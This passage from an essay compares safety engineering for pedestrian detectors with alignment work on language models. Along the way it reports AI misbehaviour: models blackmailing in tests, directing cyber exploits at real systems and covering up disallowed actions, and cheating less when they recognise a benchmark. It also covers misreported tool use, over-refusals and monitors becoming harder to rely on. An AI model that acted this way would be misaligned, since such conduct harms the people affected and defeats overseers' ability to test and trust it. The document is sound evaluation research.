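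Skilful manipulation is also hard to notice, so raters tend to miss the worst examples. A developer can address this by instructing a model to manipulate a simulated user and taking the label from the instruction, much as SMIRK takes its labels from the simulator. The developer then knows the reply was an attempt at manipulation even if no rater would notice. This works only for techniques the model can produce on request, and it leaves out manipulation that arises unintentionally, for example because training rewarded replies that kept people talking.

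### How much annotators decide for themselves

When neither the manual nor the developer's principles settle a case, the annotator does. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured this discretion in two public collections of preference comparisons about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU). They took 21 principles from a project on public input into AI rules and had GPT-4o judge, for each principle, which of two responses followed it better, if either did. Each comparison then falls into one of three groups:

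- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of comparisons. Where there was consensus, Buyl and colleagues measured how often annotators chose the other response anyway. They call this arbitrariness:

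DA = P(annotator opposes the principles | the principles agree)

The symbol | means "given that". For human annotators, DA was 28.9 per cent in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent for general preferences in PKU's. "Arbitrariness" may be too harsh, because the annotators did not work from these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list omits. GPT-4o could also have misjudged what a principle implies. A safety engineer would still worry that nobody can trace these labels to a stated principle.

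For conflicts, Buyl and colleagues gave each principle a weight w, chosen so that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w(c) − w(c′)))

comes as close as possible to the annotators' actual choices. Reward models use the same formula to compare responses. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest. That is unsurprising in data collected to reduce harm. No principle won all its conflicts, so annotators were not applying a strict hierarchy.

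The researchers then compared these rankings with those of trained models by measuring the share of pairs of principles that two rankings put in opposite order. On Anthropic's data, two reward models they trained differed from the human ranking on 14 and 21 per cent of pairs. The language models trained with these reward models differed on 71 and 44 per cent, up slightly from 69 and 39 per cent before that training. The reward models had learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models had not. Both language models were small. The researchers also asked them which response was better instead of observing what they did, so the result concerns the models' stated judgements rather than the values they act on.

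Buyl and colleagues want data sets to document how annotators decide between conflicting principles, and why. A developer could turn this into a data requirement that annotators record which principle prevailed for every label where principles conflict. A reviewer could then see these decisions and object to them.

### The same examples, several motives

Even if a developer meets all the data requirements for manipulation and the trained model gives the right response in every example, the model may not have learned to avoid manipulating users. It may instead have learned to avoid whatever raters would call manipulative, or to avoid manipulation only when someone might be checking.

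Training reduces a loss, which for a learned rule h is

L(h) = Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures the error on example i. If two rules give the same output for every xᵢ, they have the same loss, so the examples give no reason to prefer one to the other. More examples on which the rules agree don't help. The developer needs an input on which they disagree, together with the correct label.

Engineers can often solve the same problem in perception. If a classifier uses snow in the background to tell two kinds of animal apart, engineers can add pictures of each kind with and without snow, and anyone can label those pictures. SMIRK's cylinders had a similar purpose, since without them "pedestrian" and "object on the road" would have applied to the same training examples.

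Separating examples are much harder to get for manipulation. "Don't manipulate" and "don't do what raters call manipulative" differ only on replies that raters misjudge, and raters will mislabel those replies. Labels taken from instructions help with some of these cases. To test whether the model behaves well only when observed, the developer has to convince it that nobody is checking while it is in training or in a test the developer set up.

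This argument doesn't prove that the model will learn the wrong motive. Every finite data set fits many rules, but pedestrian detectors still work because learning algorithms and previous training make some rules more likely than others. Similarly, a language model that has read a great deal about honesty may well learn honesty more readily than a complicated imitation of it. A developer who counts on this is relying on the learning algorithm and previous training rather than on the data requirements, and needs separate evidence that they favor honesty.

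### Training on actions and training on reasons

Some of that evidence comes from Anthropic's response to the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios similar to the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, even though the data were excellent by the usual criteria, since they closely resembled the tests and always showed the right action.

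Next they changed how the assistant explained itself. While generating the transcripts, they instructed the model to think carefully about ethics and act transparently, then removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing, but now discussed its values and obligations. In another data set, users faced the dilemma and the assistant advised them.

| Training data | Size | Misconduct in the tests |
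|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate automated audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in such audits. Anthropic had used test-like scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

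The less similar data worked better here, which fits poorly with the relevance criterion. An engineer would not expect to improve a pedestrian detector by replacing street scenes with conversations about road safety. But the format was not enough by itself. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

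Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining them works best. The results support this for the behaviour tested, but are weaker evidence about motive, because a model could learn to give admirable reasons as well as to act admirably. The researchers say that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

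Narrower training sometimes generalises too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery, by improving scores on several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

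Models have also misbehaved outside such tests. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, says Anthropic needs to study what happens inside its models partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

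Lindsey's team now puts more effort into finding out why models misbehave, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team therefore also examines the model's internal activations, which might distinguish motives that produce identical answers on all the training data.

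## Coverage arguments

A developer can meet every data requirement and still have only a finite set of examples and tests. The finished system will meet situations that are in neither. A coverage argument gives reasons to trust it there anyway. Engineers divide the operating domain into kinds of situation, test the system in a selection of them, and infer how it will behave in the rest. The inference rests on four premises:

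1. Known dimensions, such as light and weather, divide the operating domain into cells.
2. The system behaves similarly throughout each cell.
3. The tests sample the cells in proportion to risk.
4. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in operation.

### A street scene in 81 versions

Engineers usually start from a checklist when choosing dimensions. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, uses one whose headings are the road, constraints such as speed limits and traffic, the objects on the road, and the environment. Suppose the engineers of a pedestrian detector pick four dimensions with three values each. The light can be day, dusk or night, and the weather clear, rain or snow. The pedestrian can be fully visible, have hidden legs or have one side hidden, and can be standing, walking or crouching. That makes 3 × 3 ×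 3 × 3 = 81 cells, which a team could test, while ten such dimensions would make 59,049.

Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every two values from different dimensions appear together at least once. For the 81 cells, nine scenes are enough:

| Scene | Light | Weather | Hidden | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Nothing | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Legs | Walking |
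| 3 | Day | Snow | One side | Crouching |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Legs | Crouching |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | One side | Standing |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Nothing | Walking |
| 7 | Night | Clear | One side | Walking |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Nothing | Crouching |
| 9 | Night | Snow | Legs | Standing |

There are 54 pairs of values, and each scene contains six of them, so the nine scenes include every pair exactly once. Even with ten dimensions, fewer than 20 scenes would cover every pair.

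Engineers who rely on pairwise coverage assume that failures depend on no more than two conditions at a time. The nine test scenes contain only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three conditions. They include snow at night, someone crouching at night, and someone crouching in snow, but not someone crouching in snow at night. A detector that fails only on that last combination would pass all nine tests.

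The grid also depends on somebody thinking of the right dimensions. One engineer interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues asked, "How do you define coverage?" and wondered whether to divide images of children by the size of the box around them or by the conditions, and how to tell whether the children were varied enough. Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020 and found that three included rain and none included snow or fog. Three had night pictures, but their labels didn't record whether the headlights were on low or high beam.

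Hsu tested the collision warnings of eleven cars on a track without street lighting. Night-time results differed significantly from daytime results overall, but were similar when the headlights were on high beam. Some cars also took longer to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing. No pattern was common to all eleven cars, so a grid that finds the weak cells of one car may miss those of another. Still, engineers can easily describe a gap such as "no snow" and can fill it in winter.

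### What a clean record proves

Suppose the detector passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, engineers set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

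This describes the average failure rate over whatever the tests sampled. If the 81 cells are equally common, a detector that fails half the time in one cell and never in the others fails 0.6 per cent of the time overall, which is within the bound. To show a rate below 1 per cent in every cell, engineers would need about 300 clean tests in each, or 24,300 in all. The tests also have to be independent. Ten seconds of video can contain 300 frames, but if they all show the same woman at the same crossing, they are closer to one test than to 300. If engineers find a failure and retrain the detector, they must start the count again, because the earlier tests were of a different detector.

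Test driving alone can't practically show that serious accidents are rare enough. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees gave the example of a requirement not to collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without a collision, or about 340 years for a thousand cars driving day and night. Engineers therefore have to rely on simulation, separate evidence about each component, and the premises of the coverage argument.

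### The long tail

Another interviewee said that cars will end up in situations "that no one could predict", and that people handle these much better than neural networks do. Each kind of situation, such as a sofa in the fast lane or a child dressed as a cardboard robot, is rare. But there may be a great many kinds, and how much testing helps depends on how many there are.

In two hypothetical cities, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 kilometres on average. Testers drive a million kilometres in each city, and engineers fix the car's response to every kind of surprise the testers meet.

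| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Each kind occurs once every | 100,000 km | 1 billion km |
| Kinds met in testing | Almost certainly all | About 1,000 |
| Unfixed surprises after repairs | One per 22 million km | One per 1,001 km |

The testers have met about 1,000 surprises in both cities, and the engineers have worked at least as hard in City B, but the car there is hardly any safer. City B has a long tail of rare situations that together make up a large share of the risk.

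Engineers can tell from the testers' log which city they are in. In City A, each kind of surprise appears about ten times, whereas in City B almost every entry is of a new kind. According to an estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the share of the surprises so far whose kind has appeared only once. Engineers can use this estimate to tell that the tail is long, but not to find out what is in it.

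Carmakers have some protection against rare cases, because a car that brakes for every obstacle doesn't have to recognize a sofa to avoid hitting it. A chatbot has no equally safe response to an unfamiliar request.

### Searching 3,307 values for conflicts

The most ambitious attempt to cover values in this way is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had a language model write a request for each pair that brings the two into conflict. In one request, the user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, without any moral lesson, which sets responsible creativity against moral instruction.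 They also had models write versions in which the user already leans towards one side, and ended up with over 300,000 distinct scenarios.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For every scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 for an answer that strongly opposes it to 6 for one that strongly favours it. The researchers used these scales to score the answers and then calculated

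D = max(σ₁, σ₂)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on one value and σ₂ the standard deviation on the other. Taking the larger one catches scenarios where the models agree about one value but split over the other. Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high if D was at least 1.5. This happens, for example, if six models score 5 and six score 2. It also happens if eleven models score 6 and one scores 0, which gives 1.66, so a high score can come from a single eccentric model. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the models diverged widely.

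The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged each answer, and an answer failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least.

If five very different answers all fail, the document may not permit any answer. Zhang and colleagues found such cases. When a user asked for information that could serve either research or harm, helping broke the document's safety rules and refusing broke its instruction to assume best intentions. However, some of the link between disagreement and failure comes from how failure is scored. If a passage is so vague that judges call every answer ambiguous, all the answers count as failures, whatever the models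 do.

The judges also often disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict about 72 per cent of the time on average. Because they passed most answers, they would have agreed about 52 per cent of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

This is usually called moderate. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because it left out well-established theories. If one judge's objection were enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7 per cent. The contrast between high- and low-disagreement scenarios is therefore better evidence than either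 percentage alone.

### How much of the space the test reached

A list of 3,307 values contains 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 pairs. The sample of 150,000 pairs covers 2.7 per cent of them. Many conflicts involve more than two values. If a girl tells a chatbot that she plans to run away from home and asks it not to tell anyone, her privacy, her safety and her parents' responsibility for her all matter. The list contains about six billion combinations of three values.

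A small share of the pairs can still be informative, just as a poll of a thousand voters can. By the 3/n rule, a random sample of 150,000 pairs will very probably include at least one example of any problem that affects more than 1 pair in 50,000, or about 109 pairs in total. A problem confined to 20 pairs would have a 57 per cent chance of being missed. The sample therefore works well for estimating how common conflicts are, but much less well for showing that no serious one remains.

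The developer could use larger cells. The list also groups its values into 26 categories, which form only 325 pairs, so a random sample of 150,000 would reach each pair hundreds of times on average. But then one cell contains conflicts that have little in common, and passing a few hundred tests in it is weak evidence about the other conflicts there. Engineers face the same choice when they decide whether "rain" is one value or five, but they can at least measure rainfall and see how quickly the detector gets worse as it increases.

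Zhang and colleagues' scenarios also do not fit the premise about risk. The models that wrote the scenarios refused many of the most dangerous requests, so the biological and chemical cases that a safety engineer would want to over-sample are under-represented.

### When one more fact changes the answer

Researchers don't agree on what the dimensions of value are. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) uses 16 values taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles, and cites earlier work that used sets of three and six. Engineers' grids for perception differ too, but engineers correct them after crashes and near misses. If a detector keeps failing when the sun is low, they add the angle of the sun to the grid. People can correct a list of values in the same way only if they recognise a value failure as a failure.

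It is also unclear whether a pair of values makes a usable cell. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 language models which of two values they put first, and allowed them to answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 per cent of the answers were one of these last two. These are models' answers rather than people's, but "it depends" seems the right reply to a question like "privacy or protection?" If so, no single verdict is right for every case in the cell.

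For example, a woman might ask a chatbot to help her find her former husband's new address. If she wants to forward his post, helping is probably fine. If a court has ordered her to stay away from him, helping is dangerous. Both requests set helpfulness against privacy, and they could be identical up to the sentence that mentions the court. A developer could add court orders to the list of dimensions, but the list would still miss cases where he is hiding from her and never went to court, or where she is trying to warn him about a gas leak. These facts can change whether the chatbot should help, whereas an umbrella or a red coat in a street scene may make a pedestrian harder to detect but doesn't change the correct label.

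A model's behaviour can also change when the right answer stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4, a small open model, would give a harmful answer was less than one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A tester who used only the original could reasonably have recorded a pass. The researchers tested only small models, and larger ones may be more consistent, but a developer who wants to rely on similarity within a cell has to measure it first.

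### Sampling from real use

Without a list of dimensions to build a grid from, developers can instead draw tests at random from what people actually ask, which is more like testing a car on public roads than on a track. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. With this method, developers don't have to decide in advance whether the conversations vary by topic, tone or value. Coverage depends on how many conversations they sample and how well the checker recognises misbehaviour.

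Across three releases, Williams and colleagues looked at types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

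They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they would miss it. They had about 700,000 sampled replies, and assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. With 95 per cent confidence, the limit is 0.00286 per cent, or about 20/n, where n is the number of replies. This is higher than 3/n because detection is assumed to require ten appearances instead of one and the guarantee has to hold for ten kinds at once.

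That limit is impressive for a test, but it still allows many failures in a deployed product. People send language models billions of queries a day, and a misbehaviour just under the limit could occur 28,000 times in every billion replies. Williams and colleagues point out that a million simulated conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30 million. Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only when a more capable model arrives.

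### Models that recognise a test

A pedestrian detector may perform differently on a test track because the dummy looks unlike a person, not because it recognises the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran cleaner during them, but only because engineers had written software to do this. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Williams and colleagues measured how well a model can tell tests from real use. They showed GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each was a test. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. Drawing tests from real use therefore removes most of the clues that they are tests.

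How models use this knowledge is less clear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found at OpenAI that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for models that most often guessed the purpose wrong, so some of the apparent misbehaviour may have come from models trying to pass a test they had misunderstood.

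Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seems to react differently. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that its near-zero cheating rate in most of the purpose-built environments is partly due to an ability to recognise such environments.

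Engineers can often tell which way a car test is biased and allow for it. If a dummy is harder to detect than a person, for instance, the test is too strict. The bias in tests of language models apparently differs between models in both direction and size, and can change from one release to the next. A developer therefore has to measure it again each time, as OpenAI has now started to do, and this requires watching the model in real use. That may be getting harder. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

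### Letting disagreement choose the tests

A defender of coverage arguments can accept much of this and reply that nobody needs to search all 5.47 million pairs evenly. Zhang and colleagues found that the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed most were more than 13 times as likely to make all five fail as those on which they disagreed least. The models had all learned from the same document, so when they interpret it differently, the document is probably unclear. A developer can generate hundreds of thousands of scenarios, discard those on which models agree, and have people review the few hundred on which they disagree most.

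Disagreement also exposed gaps in the document where no model had broken a rule. In one scenario, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternatives. The judges passed all the answers, so the document gave no reason to prefer the helpful refusals. Adding one more example could fix this.

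Searching for disagreement between models can't find mistakes that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the document required models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Someone could defend the refusal by citing the document's requirement for factual accuracy, but either way, the search would have missed the case. Models trained on much the same text probably share many blind spots, as raters do, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent witnesses.

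### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The other reply is that the 3/n rule assumes testers wait for failures to happen. They can instead make failures more common and correct for it, as engineers already do when they over-sample emergencies and weight each result by p(x)/q(x) to estimate the failure rate on the road.

Angell and colleagues applied the same idea, called importance sampling, to the answers a model might give to a single request. A model chooses its words partly at random, so one safe answer doesn't show that the next will be safe. When the researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B once each, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When they asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. To avoid asking so often, they made an altered version of the model that misbehaves more readily, sampled k answers from that, and calculated

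estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would give that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered one would. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the real one. The estimated risk is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the real model would probably have included no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

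Developers then need to get from single requests to a whole population of users. If a share s of requests carries a risk above some threshold, the probability that at least one of n requests does is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If s is 1 in 10,000, the chance of the problem occurring at least once is 1 per cent in a hundred requests and 63 per cent in ten thousand. The problem may therefore not appear in a small test even when it is almost certain to occur once the product is in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, uses the riskiest requests in a test set to forecast how the risk grows with the number of users. The forecast depends on past requests being representative of future ones. Angell and colleagues successfully predicted the worst risks among requests they had held back, but they had split rewordings of the same questions at random, so many of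 the "new" requests were versions of questions already in the test set. Predicting the risk of unfamiliar requests would be harder.

These methods weaken the objection that testing can never reach rare failures. Importance sampling needs access to the model's internal parameters, which developers have for their own models. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason before replying, though they explain how to extend it to longer conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to make a model misbehave.

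The estimate is still only as accurate as the judge that decides whether h is 0 or 1. A judge can usually recognise instructions for making a bomb. Suppose instead that a chatbot very occasionally gives a lonely man kind-sounding advice that makes him a little more dependent on it. If the judge labels every such answer harmless, h is always 0 and the estimated risk is zero, however many answers the developer samples.

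## Performance thresholds derived from harm

A test can estimate how often a detector misses pedestrians, but someone still has to decide how many misses are too many. Engineers write this decision into a performance envelope, which states the required performance levels and the conditions in which they must be met. They set these levels by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent.

### From the crossing to the camera

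Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, do this for a self-driving car on a town road in the UK. The car drives itself only in daylight, though in variable weather, and the researchers assume that people cross only at the crossing. (Uber's engineers made a similar assumption before the crash in Tempe, but here it just keeps the example simple.) The safety requirement is that the car must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this the researchers derive three requirements for the component that detects objects:

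- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing.
- It misses each of them in no more than 1 frame out of 5.
- It places each of them within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The 50 metres come from the brakes. The car travels at up to 60 km/h, and comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second, so the car needs three seconds to stop. Gauerhof and colleagues put the stopping distance at around 50 metres. But a car that brakes steadily from 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, covers only

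16.7 × 3 / 2 = 25 metres

The researchers don't explain the other 25 metres. The car would cover that distance in 1.5 seconds at full speed, so it may be a reasonable allowance for deciding whether to brake, or it may be a mistake. Readers can notice the omission because the researchers wrote down their derivation.

The other numbers involve more judgement. "Close to the crossing" means within one metre, and the car treats anyone that close as intending to cross. It will therefore sometimes stop for a person who is only waiting for a friend, but the detector doesn't have to infer intentions. The researchers set the limit at 50 centimetres because they judged that this leaves a sufficient safety margin.

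### Why one missed frame is tolerable

The camera takes 30 images per second, and the car moves 56 centimetres between images. If the detector misses a man in one frame and finds him in the next, the car loses about half a metre of its 50. This design avoids even that loss because the component that receives the detections ignores changes lasting a single frame. This tolerance is also needed because the car's computer may be too slow to identify every object in every frame.

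Ten missed frames in a row would use up 5.6 metres. A detector that misses every fifth frame and one that misses ten consecutive frames out of fifty both miss 20 per cent, but only the first meets the requirement. Misses are not independent, because a man in a dark coat behind a gate is about as hard to see in the next frame as in this one. If they were independent, a detector with a 20 per cent miss rate would miss five given frames in a row only once in 3,125 times. Engineers therefore need a limit on consecutive misses as well as on the average miss rate.

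Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the 1-in-5 rule because they lacked the software to follow detections through a video, but they tested an experimental detector on single images. Averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, it missed 7 per cent of unobstructed pedestrians who were 200 to 400 pixels tall in the image and 47 per cent of those who were 50 to 75 pixels tall. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector was weakest where the car most needs an early decision. Most of the people in the dataset were also much closer than 50 metres. The team learned from the derivation which performance to measure and which data were missing, although it didn't make the detector safe.

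### What is hard about tracing a requirement

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) tried to trace every number for a system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway. They started from a requirement that the car stay within a safe area, with less than one failure per 100 million hours. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7 metres, which leaves 95 centimetres on each side. They concluded that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 66 centimetres for more than 143 consecutive frames.

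The next step turns this into targets for the machine learning model that finds lane markings. The model must classify with an accuracy of at least 0.889 and find more than 91 per cent of the markings, and more than 99.5 per cent of its detections must be correct.

Failing to detect a pedestrian may not matter if they are on the pavement, but could kill them if they are in the car's path. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) therefore calls for requirements that limit uncertainty separately for each kind of situation, according to the risk of a crash. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA, proposes finding such limits by simulation. Engineers add errors to a simulated car's picture of its surroundings and note how large the errors can get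 before the car comes too close to something. The paper notes that in practice experts set such requirements largely from experience.

Another difficulty is that some failures are systematic. If the model fails on a certain pattern of worn paint, it will fail on that pattern every time until somebody fixes the model. Shahbeigi and colleagues conclude that probabilities can't cover such failures. If engineers can reproduce a failure during validation, they have to remove its cause and go through the safety process again.

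The final accuracy target is harder to trace than the rest of the derivation because it depends partly on judgement, even though the harm is physical and the lane width is known. For errors that tend to persist from frame to frame, the team calculated that the model may be wrong at most 2.7 per cent of the time, which requires an accuracy of 0.973. It then chose 0.889, citing other protections in the car and the results of offline validation. This lower target allows about four times as many errors. The targets for finding and reporting markings still use the stricter figure, and the team leaves the full derivation to a later paper.

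### Weighing errors by their consequences

These derivations share a simple logic. If T is the rate of harm that people will tolerate, n is how often the dangerous situation arises, and k is the probability that an error in it leads to harm, then the error rate e must satisfy

e ≤ T / (n · k)

Suppose people tolerate one injury in 10 million hours of driving, a car meets two occupied crossings per hour, and one serious detection error in ten ends in an injury. The detector may then make such an error at most once in two million crossings. If accident records later show that one error in five ends in an injury, engineers have to halve the permitted error rate.

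This works because the harm is physical, people agree that it is bad, and investigators can count it without consulting the detector. Hospitals record a broken leg whether or not the software classified the injured person as a pedestrian, so investigators can use the records to discover that the threshold was wrong, or that the engineers' idea of a pedestrian left someone out.

### The record of driverless cars

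Driverless cars now have a long enough record to use in this way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its injury crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
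| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, even with a count as small as 7, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying average reaches only about 14. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95 per cent less common than expected.

The comparison is limited to surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow, and its human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo raised the human injury figures to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but that share is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. Waymo uses its safety case, not this comparison, to judge whether its cars are safe enough.

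An independent study gives similar results for a shorter period. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a page from the American road safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. They had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. That reduction was 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where data were limited, the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage. The researchers had to read the crash reports and judge by hand which crashes a person would have reported. *Rise of the machines*, the paper on the study, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

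Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, police cited Waymo's cars 12 times for driving past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, describes the cause. The cars stopped or slowed for the bus, but sometimes drove on when the software classified them as being in its way. The software wrongly prioritised clearing the bus's path over waiting. No collisions resulted, so these incidents don't appear in the table above.

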